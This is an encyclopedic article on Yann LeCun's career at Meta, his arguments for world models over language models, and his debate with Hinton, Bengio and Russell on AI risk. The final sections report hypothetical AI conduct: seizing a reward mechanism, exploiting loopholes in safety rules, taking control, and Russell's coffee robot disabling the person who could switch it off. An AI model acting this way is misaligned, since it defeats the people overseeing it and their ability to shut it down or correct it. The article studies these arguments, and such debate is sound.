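# Yann LeCun at Meta, 2013 to 2025

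## LeCun's roles at Meta, from the founding of FAIR to his exit

Yann LeCun (born 1960) is a French-American computer scientist who founded Facebook's artificial intelligence laboratory in 2013 and stayed with the company, renamed Meta in 2021, until the end of 2025. He had earlier worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where he developed convolutional neural networks from 1988. A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numerical links. A convolutional network passes the same small filter over every part of an image, so it can recognise a stroke or an edge anywhere in it. Banks used such a system to read cheques. LeCun has been a professor at New York University (NYU) since 2003, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks.

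At Meta, LeCun became at least as well known for his opinions as for his research. He argued that the technology behind ChatGPT would not lead to human-level intelligence, that fears of AI wiping out humanity were misplaced, and that companies should publish powerful models for anyone to download. For most of his time there he could not turn these opinions into company policy, although journalists often called him Meta's "AI chief".

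A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make the correct token more likely. The algorithm repeats this an enormous number of times, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model, while others can only send it requests through someone who runs it.

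### A laboratory on university terms

LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013 as founding director of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), later renamed Fundamental AI Research (Fortune, 2025). He kept his chair at NYU part-time, and the company put the laboratory's New York office a short walk from the university. LeCun has since told interviewers that before accepting the job, he set the conditions that he would not leave New York or NYU and that the laboratory would publish its research.

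The last of these conditions shaped FAIR most. Its researchers had wide freedom to choose their own problems, submitted their results to the same conferences as academics and usually released their code. LeCun had also pushed for openness elsewhere. In 2013 he and Bengio founded the International Conference on Learning Representations, which conducted its peer review in public. FAIR's terms attracted people who might otherwise have stayed at a university, which was much of their purpose. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's report on his exit, FAIR often did work with no direct tie to a commercial product.

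In 2017 FAIR released PyTorch, a free software framework for building neural networks, which became its most widely used work. A researcher writes the network as ordinary Python code, and PyTorch tracks its operations to calculate how a change in each weight would change the error. Doing this by hand for millions of weights is impractical, and earlier tools that automated it were often awkward to experiment with. OpenAI standardised on PyTorch in 2020, Tesla used it for its driver-assistance system, and a good part of Meta's competition now relies on it.

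fastText, from 2016, was a smaller thing: a library for sorting texts into categories and for representing words as lists of numbers. It builds a word's representation partly from short runs of letters, so it can make something sensible of a word it has never met. And from 2018 FAIR worked with NYU's medical school on fastMRI, an attempt to reconstruct usable scans from a fraction of the measurements, so that patients would spend less time in the machine. It is hard to see what a social network would sell on the back of that.

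### Chief scientist without a department

In January 2018 Facebook hired Jérôme Pesenti, who had been chief technology officer of IBM's big-data group, to manage both FAIR and the engineers who built AI into the company's products. LeCun stepped down as FAIR's director and became Chief AI Scientist, a move he presented as a return to research.

Some accounts omit this change. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) dates the chief scientist post to 2013, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) says he held it for twelve years. LeCun himself counts five years as founding director and seven as Chief AI Scientist, and Reuters repeats those figures. They are approximate, since December 2013 to January 2018 is just over four years, but the order of the roles is correct.

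A director hires people, divides up the budget and computing time, and is responsible for what the laboratory delivers. As Chief AI Scientist, LeCun no longer managed FAIR. He could publish, propose a research programme and attract people to it. He also had influence with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and spoke more or less freely in public. But he could not order a product team to use FAIR's ideas. He later complained that these teams had passed over "really cool stuff" from research in favour of what was safe and proven, which reflected the limits of his own post as much as their caution.

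Two reorganisations then moved the centre of Meta's AI work away from the laboratory. In June 2022 the company broke up Pesenti's central organisation, and Pesenti left. Product groups took over most of the applied engineers, and FAIR, led by Joelle Pineau, moved to Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses. That November Meta put a demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, online and withdrew it after three days because it produced racist and false text, two weeks before ChatGPT came out.

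FAIR built Meta's first widely noticed language model, Llama, released in February 2023. Within days Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), led by Ahmad Al-Dahle, who reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. The later Llama models came from that group. LeCun has said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the original Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, an account of his January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. The reporting structure is consistent with his account. It is therefore a mistake to credit him with the later Llamas or to treat his doubts about language models as the verdict of the person who was building Meta's. FAIR itself moved under Cox in early 2024, which formally brought research closer to product.

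### Llama 4 and its benchmark scores

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Trouble began almost immediately over benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

The best-documented case involves LMArena, a public website where visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. In its launch material, Meta reported a score that put Maverick second in the site's ranking. According to the small print, the score came from an "experimental" chat version, not the model Meta had put up for download. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the downloadable Maverick to the ranking, it placed 32nd.

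Other outside testers also failed to reproduce Meta's results. Al-Dahle, responding for the company, attributed the gaps to differences between the cloud services running the models, according to Particle News. He also flatly denied the more serious charge that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions.

In the Financial Times interview, which Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* dates to 2 January 2026, LeCun said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Newspapers treated this admission from inside the company as a confession. Reporting the best chat score from one variant and the best programming score from another is misleading, because nobody can download a model that achieves both. But it is not the same as training on the test questions, and nothing in LeCun's reported words contradicts Al-Dahle's denial that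 the team did so. Al-Dahle's explanation of the gaps, differences between cloud services, is incomplete because it doesn't account for the special chat version on LMArena.

LeCun was also not on the team. By his own account he had stayed away from work on the language models for two years, and by January 2026 he was leaving to start a company on the premise that they were the wrong technology. His statement about LMArena only confirms what was already public. His statement about the other benchmarks is the account of a well-placed colleague in a neighboring department, and confirmation from someone who ran the tests would be useful.

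LeCun told the newspaper that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The loss of confidence is LeCun's interpretation, though press reports in June 2025 had already described Zuckerberg's displeasure with Llama 4. Meta's subsequent actions support his claim about the sidelining.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

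In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data for other companies' models. Through the deal Meta hired Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo to staff. Wang would lead it, and Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the software site GitHub, would be in charge of products. The memo also named eleven new hires. Several researchers had come from rival companies, and newspapers reported pay offers of up to $100 million.

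FAIR became one part of this division, alongside TBD Lab, a new and much-favoured team under Wang that took over the large language models. In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had come from OpenAI and helped create ChatGPT, chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Meta now had two chief scientists. Zuckerberg said at the time that LeCun's role was not changing and that he remained chief scientist of FAIR, and LeCun said publicly that his job was still long-term research. Both statements are defensible, since LeCun had not been running the language models before Zhao arrived. But the title "Chief AI Scientist" had suggested that LeCun spoke for the whole company's science, and after July 2025 Zhao did that. The biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describes LeCun's old post as Chief AI Scientist for the FAIR team, which is roughly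 what the role had become.

After the restructuring, LeCun answered to Wang instead of Cox, SiliconANGLE reported. In August Meta split the new division into four groups: TBD Lab, FAIR, products and applied research, and infrastructure. It also dissolved the team that had inherited Llama from Al-Dahle's organisation.

In the January interview, LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He granted that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but said Wang had no experience of research or of what would attract or repel a researcher. Of the new arrangement LeCun said, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," though Particle News reports him saying in the same interview that Wang was not directing his work. His grievance seems to have been about where research now stood in the company and about being expected to keep quiet. He said that there were people at Meta,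 "including perhaps Alex", who would have liked him to stop calling language models a dead end, and he described the new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled".

LeCun said it remained to be seen whether hiring the recruits at such prices was a good idea. Some evidence came in April 2026, when the division released its first model, Muse Spark. It placed among the top five in comparisons by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, a clear recovery from Llama 4. The result doesn't address LeCun's deeper objection, which was not about how good Meta was at language models.

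### Limits on publication, layoffs and the exit

Accounts of what happened to FAIR in the second half of 2025 tend to mix public record with hearsay.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR was among the groups that lost people, as The Daily Star's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company* notes, while TBD Lab kept its new staff. Wang argued in a memo that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun's departure followed within weeks.

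The evidence for limits on publication is weaker. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* relays reports that Meta had tightened its controls on research papers and that FAIR's researchers saw this as a restriction of their academic freedom. If the reports are true, the controls affected a central condition on which LeCun had joined in 2013. But the sources are unnamed, and the number of papers stopped or delayed is unknown. The same article cites insiders who said LeCun had considered leaving in mid-2025, and a Bloomberg report that he struggled to get money for fundamental research. It also mentions a political rift, with LeCun criticising the Trump administration while Zuckerberg supported parts of its economic policy. Their public statements made the disagreement plain, but the idea that it helped to drive LeCun out is conjecture.

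On 11 November the Financial Times, citing people familiar with his conversations, reported that LeCun planned to leave Meta and found a company. He confirmed this on 19 November in a LinkedIn post, where he called FAIR's impact "spectacular" and its creation his proudest non-technical achievement. He also thanked Zuckerberg, Cox and two other executives, and said that Meta would be a partner of the new company. Briefly's *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years* carries Business Insider's report that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the partnership but gave no details.

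Six weeks later, LeCun said in an interview that staying had become "politically difficult". eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026) quotes a calmer explanation that he gave the magazine WIRED in March 2026. He said that Meta "had to basically catch up with the industry on LLMs", which did not interest him, so he went to Zuckerberg and said that he could pursue his own research "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta". By his account, Zuckerberg replied that they could work together.

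These accounts are compatible, but they all come from LeCun. Zuckerberg has not given a comparable account of the break. The disagreement over research is the best-supported reason for LeCun's departure, because he had been voicing it for years before he had any quarrel with Wang, and because Meta's spending in 2025 shows that the company took the other side. It is harder to tell from outside how much the new boss, the layoffs and the rules on papers contributed, though they would have given most people in his position a reason to leave.

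### AMI Labs

The new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), is headquartered in Paris. It builds world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will change after a given action. LeCun had been working on these at FAIR, and the company continues that research.

LeCun is executive chairman of the startup and remains a professor at NYU. He told the Financial Times that he was "too disorganized for this, and also too old" to be chief executive, so he has again taken a post in which he sets the direction and someone else manages, this time with staff who have all chosen to pursue that direction. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who sold an earlier startup, Wit.ai, to Facebook in 2015 and later led Nabla, a French company that makes software for doctors. Several colleagues came from Meta. Laurent Solly, Meta's former vice-president for Europe, is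 chief operating officer, and Michael Rabbat, a former director of research science at Meta, leads the work on world models. Pascale Fung and Saining Xie hold the senior research posts.

Smith (2025) reported in December, before the company had launched, that it was in talks with investors at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) specifies that this valuation excludes the new money, so the company was worth about $4.5 billion on paper after the investment. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office led the round, and Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota's venture fund joined it. The sum was remarkable for a firm less than three months old, though it was less than a tenth of what Meta had paid for its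 share of Scale AI.

Meta is not among the investors. LeCun announced Meta as a partner in November 2025, but in March 2026 the two companies still described a partnership as under discussion. LeCun suggested that AMI's models might one day power the assistant in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. He had written in November that the startup's applications would overlap with Meta's business in some sectors but not in others, and gave this as a reason for working outside Meta.

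AMI Labs' website lists its target fields as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. It promises open publications and open-source code, much as FAIR did. In June 2026 the site named no product. The company's first announced partner is Nabla, and VentureBeat reports that the partnership aims to simulate the complexity of busy healthcare settings and reduce the mental load on staff. Nabla is LeBrun's former company, so the partnership is weak evidence of demand from outside customers. AMI does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years, though LeCun said in January 2026 that early "baby" versions of its systems should be ready within a year, with full-scale ones some years after that.

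## Language models or world models

LeCun has made a weaker and a stronger claim against large language models (LLMs). Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said that researchers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". This weaker claim allows for a language model with something added, and it is much easier to defend than the stronger one. He made the stronger claim at the VivaTech fair in Paris, after he had left Meta. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through LLMs, though he granted that they were superhuman at translation and some coding.

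LeCun's most general argument is that fluency misleads people. In a 2024 interview covered by TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*, he said language models show that "you can manipulate language and not be smart", and he rated their intelligence below a house cat's. This is a fair warning against inferring intelligence from good prose, but it doesn't show that a fluent system lacks intelligence, so his case depends on his more technical arguments.

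### Compounding errors

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.01, about 37% of 100-token answers and about 0.004% of 1,000-token answers stay correct. In talks from 2023 on, LeCun concluded from this that such models were doomed and that no amount of tuning would make them reliable.

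The arithmetic is right, but it depends on errors being independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to undo. None of these conditions holds in general. Most tokens in a sentence are largely determined by the context, and only a few involve a real choice. A model can also write "that can't be right" and correct itself. If it repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate drops from 0.01 to 0.0001 per token, and about 90% of 1,000-token answers end up correct. Outside checking helps as much. If 37% of attempts are correct and a program can recognise a correct one, ten attempts include at least one correct answer about 99% of the time.

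The argument still applies to long tasks where nobody can tell a good step from a bad one until much later, or where a mistake can't be undone, as when a robot drops a glass.

LeCun also objects to how language models compute. A model does the same amount of work for every token, however hard the question. In his keynote at the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision, published in Chinese in 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he said that no reasoning happens while a model produces a single token. Models compensate by generating a chain of thought, a long run of intermediate text, which LeCun regards as a workaround. He wants a system that searches over possible outcomes before it acts.

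### What a four-year-old has seen

In the same keynote, LeCun compared the text used to train a language model with what a child sees. He said that a typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, roughly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

A child's two eyes send signals to the brain through about two million nerve fibres, each carrying, on LeCun's estimate, one byte a second. In earlier talks he put a four-year-old's waking life at 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Multiplying the two gives about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the model's text. (The published keynote has 60,000 waking hours, which must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours.)

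A small child has taken in as much data as the largest text collection holds, and LeCun infers that text alone is too little. But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text contains what billions of people thought worth writing down about the world. LeCun answers that redundancy is useful, because a learner can only discover structure in data whose parts can be predicted from one another. Blind children are a harder problem for his argument, since they receive none of the optic nerve's 10^14 bytes and still grow up with human intelligence. Touch and hearing must supply what they need, at far lower data rates.

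The comparison also applies only to models trained on text alone, and leading developers now train theirs on images, audio and video too. LeCun must therefore also argue that predicting the next piece of data is the wrong way to learn from video.

LeCun argues that video is harder to predict than text because a model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary but can't list every possible next video frame. If a camera records the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether somebody walks in, which the current frame doesn't show. A network that must predict every pixel either blurs the possible futures together or uses its capacity on detail that nobody could predict.

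### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun set out his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper without experiments. It describes a machine with six parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts what would follow from an action. A cost module scores predicted states using fixed rules and a learned estimate of later costs. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states, and a configurator adjusts the other parts to the task.

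The paper's proposal for training the world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). For example, when part of a video clip is hidden, one encoder, a neural network, turns the visible part into a list of numbers called a representation. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second representation from the first. Training reduces the loss, the distance between the predicted representation and the actual one. Because the target is a representation rather than pixels, the encoders can leave out fluttering leaves in the background and keep the path of a ball.

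This freedom means that both encoders can output the same numbers for every input. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. A pixel predictor can't collapse in this way because its target is fixed.

There are several ways to prevent the network from producing a constant output. In the video models that FAIR built, the second encoder's weights are a slow moving average of the first encoder's, and the loss doesn't train them directly. This works in practice, though there is little theory to explain why. Another method adds a term to the loss that penalises the network when any number in the representation varies too little across inputs, or when two of the numbers carry the same information. A constant output has no variance, so this term rules it out.

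To plan, the system also needs a predictor that takes an action as input. It then works roughly like this:

1. Encode the current camera image, and encode an image of the goal.
2. Propose many sequences of actions and use the predictor to work out the representation each would lead to.
3. Give each sequence a cost, such as the distance between its predicted outcome and the goal.
4. Search for the sequence with the lowest cost, carry out its first action, look again and repeat.

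Designers can add other cost functions, and LeCun's proposed safety guardrails rely on this. The design's main attraction is that, if the predictions are good, a new task requires only a new goal and no further training.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The best test from LeCun's years at Meta is V-JEPA 2, which FAIR released in June 2025. Researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action data. They then froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. They used the predictor to plan actions for arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

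The arm reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When it had to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, it succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a rival system that learned by imitating human operators, succeeded at that last task 15% of the time with the cup and 10% with the box.

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, and they support LeCun's idea that a machine can learn most of what it needs by watching. But they are far from showing that a robot could do housework. The researchers ran about twenty trials per task and had to give the arm intermediate images as subgoals for picking and placing. Each action took around 16 seconds to plan, and the results were sensitive to the camera's position. Octo was also a fairly small model, so beating it is weak evidence of how the method compares with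 the strongest robot systems built on language models.

### A small text model against large ones

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, which made a more direct comparison with language models. The hypothesis is that, as networks grow, those trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way. Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of it for an idealised case. If separately trained JEPAs learn from pairs of observations that relate the same states of the world, their representations agree up to a rotation.

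In their account, what a network learns depends on the choice of pairs. Two captions of the same scene have little in common besides the scene. A language model trains on the beginning of a document and its continuation, which also share the author's style and choice of words. A network that learns from pairs of this second kind uses part of its representation for features that have no counterpart in an image.

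The experiment used a text JEPA with 109 million parameters (adjustable weights), trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images. To measure its agreement with DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the test takes matching texts and images, finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation, and counts the overlap. The JEPA scored 0.184, while the best language model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.154 with 72 billion parameters. On the same training texts, the JEPA needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement.

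This measures agreement between representations, not reasoning. The 109-million-parameter model is not suited to proving theorems or fixing programs, and even its winning score means that fewer than two in ten neighbours match. It also learned from texts attached to images, which helps in a comparison with an image model, whereas Qwen learned from text of all kinds. The comparison on identical texts is fairer, and it does favour JEPA. But the analysis leaves out predictors that take actions as input, which a planner needs. The text JEPA also learned its representation of the visual world from text, which is in tension with the argument that text is too poor a source.

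### The case for language models

LeCun's opponents can argue that the meaning of "language model" has changed. Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models on large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. Models trained this way learn to test a step and abandon a bad approach. They also use tools to run code, look things up and check proofs. By July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

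The strongest evidence came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including near-simultaneous proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. A 16-year-old with an AI pipeline on her laptop settled several conjectures in combinatorics.

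This is very hard to reconcile with the compounding-error argument. If errors were independent and permanent, even a 50% chance of getting all 17 million lines right would require an error rate of about one per 25 million lines. Claude did not need such accuracy because it worked with a checker.

The proof also meets much of LeCun's own definition of intelligence. In the September keynote, he said real intelligence is the ability to invent new skills for new problems, rather than a store of knowledge and trained routines. Claude could not have retrieved a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no text contained one.

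LeCun has two replies. The first is that a human helped. Alpöge guided the work until "Claude began to leave me in awe", as quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), and VentureBeat notes that people still supply the initial strategies. That matters for claims about autonomy, but it doesn't mean the rest of the proof was recall. His better reply is that mathematics consists of symbols, which he has always said language models handle well, and that a proof checker gives them a certainty the physical world never will. This is consistent, but if research mathematics counts as mere symbols, then so does a great deal of science, engineering and office work, and his claim narrows to one about bodies, perception and learning speed.

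### Wang's essay and LeCun's joke

Two days after the proof, Alexandr Wang, who had quarreled with LeCun over language models, published an essay on X titled *Superintelligence is Arriving*. He argued that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He wrote that the remaining obstacles were "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He doubted that humanity could keep control of AI that improved itself without limits and rejected any "handover" of society to it. After a public outcry, he added that this path was not inevitable and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months.

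The step from mathematics to AI research is the weak part of the essay. Lean can check a proof immediately, but testing an idea about training may take weeks of computing time and give an ambiguous result. Wang acknowledges experimentation as an obstacle, but it could be a large one.

LeCun responded that weekend by joking that he had just learned we have superintelligence, but still no fully self-driving cars. Press accounts differ on whom he was answering. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, contrasts the remark with Wang's essay and renders it as "une drôle de superintelligence", an odd superintelligence. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* presents it as a reply to both Wang and Elon Musk. The Telugu daily Andhrajyothy (2026), which describes the exchange most fully, has him replying to Musk, who had announced that superintelligence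 had unequivocally arrived. Musk is the more likely target, partly because LeCun's wording fits Musk's claim that superintelligence was already here, whereas Wang had said only that it was coming.

### Cars and dishwashers

LeCun had used the driving example long before the Riemann proof. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that no self-driving car could teach itself to drive "in 20 hours of practice", as a 17-year-old does (Gairola, 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*). The November joke was about Level 5 driving, which means driving anywhere and in any conditions that a person could manage. It is easy to confuse learning to drive that quickly with Level 5 driving, and then to conclude that "AI can't drive", which is false.

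Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. In the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. They operate at Level 4, meaning without a driver but only within set areas and conditions. On 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its city service. LeCun would expect such a system to make this kind of mistake at an unfamiliar road closure.

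LeCun is right that AI systems cannot drive at Level 5, but wrong that they cannot drive in the sense most people mean. He is also right that they cannot learn to drive in a few hours, as a teenager does. Developers have enormous amounts of recorded driving, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* quotes his complaint that imitating it should have been enough and wasn't. In his keynote he added that the cars closest to full autonomy rely on a great deal of hand engineering, including explicit world models. Waymo's success therefore does not refute him, and it is not a triumph for language models either.

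The teenager, though, has had seventeen years of seeing, moving and riding in cars before the 20 hours of practice. LeCun would agree, since he wants machines to acquire that background. The fair comparison is with a system trained first on a lot of video and then given a little practice, which is how FAIR trained V-JEPA 2. Language models do something similar with text, and can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

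The record on household robots is closer to LeCun's description. He says that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher almost without being taught, and that no AI can. The robotics company Figure showed a humanoid robot loading a dishwasher in September 2025, but it had trained the robot on demonstrations of that task and did not show that it could cope with every kitchen. Andhrajyothy reports that Musk recently acknowledged unsolved problems with the safety, design and durability of Tesla's Optimus robot.

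### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "language model" means. If it means a network that only predicts text, LeCun's weaker claim looks correct, and the leading laboratories have acted on it by adding reinforcement learning, tools and other kinds of data. If it also covers the resulting systems, there is strong evidence against his stronger claim in mathematics and programming, and the claim is untested in many other areas.

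The central question is whether skills learned on tasks where a program can check the answer carry over to tasks where no program can. If a robot built on a language model could tidy unfamiliar homes as reliably as a ten-year-old, with no demonstrations of those chores, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. So would a car that started from general pretraining and learned to drive safely in a new country from 20 hours of practice. If the same models kept failing at both while continuing to prove theorems, that would match his prediction.

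His own programme also needs a positive result. The most convincing would be for a JEPA planner to beat the best robot systems derived from language models on long household tasks, using the same data and computing power, in tests run by someone other than AMI Labs. In January 2026 he promised early versions of the company's systems, which are due around the turn of the year.

LeCun and Wang could also both be partly right. LeCun thinks human-level AI needs an architecture that nobody has yet made to work at scale, and Wang thinks language models will soon do AI research. If Wang is right, language models could find that architecture.

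## Whether AI could destroy humanity: LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, disagree about this risk. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio moved much of his research towards it. LeCun isn't worried "at all", according to an October 2026 interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

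LeCun is confident partly because he has a low opinion of language models. But he also expects machines to surpass people one day, and he thinks those machines will be safe too. Proving him wrong about language models would therefore not settle the dispute.

### LeCun's case

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short 2019 Scientific American article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that humans evolved this drive, and that intelligence does not produce it any more than horns do. Because AI did not evolve, they argued, it has no survival instinct and would want power only if somebody built that desire in. LeCun has also pointed to the orangutan, an intelligent animal that lives mostly alone and doesn't try to dominate other orangutans.

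The orangutan shows that a fairly intelligent creature can lack such ambitions, but not whether the methods companies use to train AI will produce AI that lacks them.

LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made aircraft safe, by building it, finding the faults and fixing them. He has pointed out that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026) in the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction, saying that today's systems are not smart enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful one to appear suddenly.

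He added that current AI mostly repeats knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development. Software is a large exception, because banks, hospitals and power grids all run on it.

### Hinton's and Bengio's case

Hinton and Bengio worry about subgoals, which a system pursues because they help with its assigned task. They don't expect AI to resent people. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) relays Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. Hinton says a moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realise that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in.

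Hinton thinks a system needs to keep running, and to have some control over its surroundings, to accomplish almost anything. He worries that a superintelligent machine would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done", though he doesn't think it would stupidly misread its orders. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and he compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

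In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says that he had known the arguments for some time but took them seriously only after ChatGPT, when he thought about his children's future. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he answers the sceptics one by one. He starts from the fact that nobody knows how to ensure that a system smarter than people will behave as its developers intend, and he thinks this puts the burden of proof on anyone who says there is nothing to worry about.

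He has two answers to the claim that an AI would have dangerous drives only if somebody built them in. Somebody might do it on purpose, since a small minority of people would welcome AI rulers. The drives could also arise as side effects. A system trained to maximise a reward could do best by seizing the mechanism that delivers the reward, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking the mechanism back.

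Bengio argues that an AI system may find loopholes in its safety rules. Suppose developers give a system a goal and a set of rules, in ordinary language, about what it must not do. If the system can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rules, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find a reading that follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose. Corporate lawyers do this with laws, and legislators close the loopholes afterwards. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to do the same with a system smarter than the best legal team.

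Bengio also rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a tiny probability decisive. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. These estimates are educated hunches, and he agrees that they can't drive policy alone, but 5% is not a tiny probability and is far from LeCun's view.

### The coffee robot of 2019

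LeCun's article led to a long public exchange on Facebook, which is still the clearest record of the disagreement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell said that the robot's best strategy always includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

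Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the robot's chance of being switched off is p. The expected value is 1 − p if the robot leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing the button is better however small p is.

LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguard terms in its objective. He too is right in the toy problem. If disabling the person carries a penalty of K, pressing the button yields 1 − K, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever K is larger than p. He added that designers could insert new terms when bad behaviour appeared, that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, and that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. As a last resort, he said, a second machine built solely to stop the first would win, because specialised machines always beat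 general ones. That rule has held up poorly, since general language models have displaced specialised systems in translation and much else.

Zador objected that attacking people is a poor strategy in the real world because they retaliate. Russell answered that he meant his example only to show that dangerous behaviour can arise without a built-in wish for power.

They then argued about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks once it saw the harm, and gave this as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell took the same story as proof of his point, because capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both readings are fair, since the company did correct the objective, but only after the damage was done.

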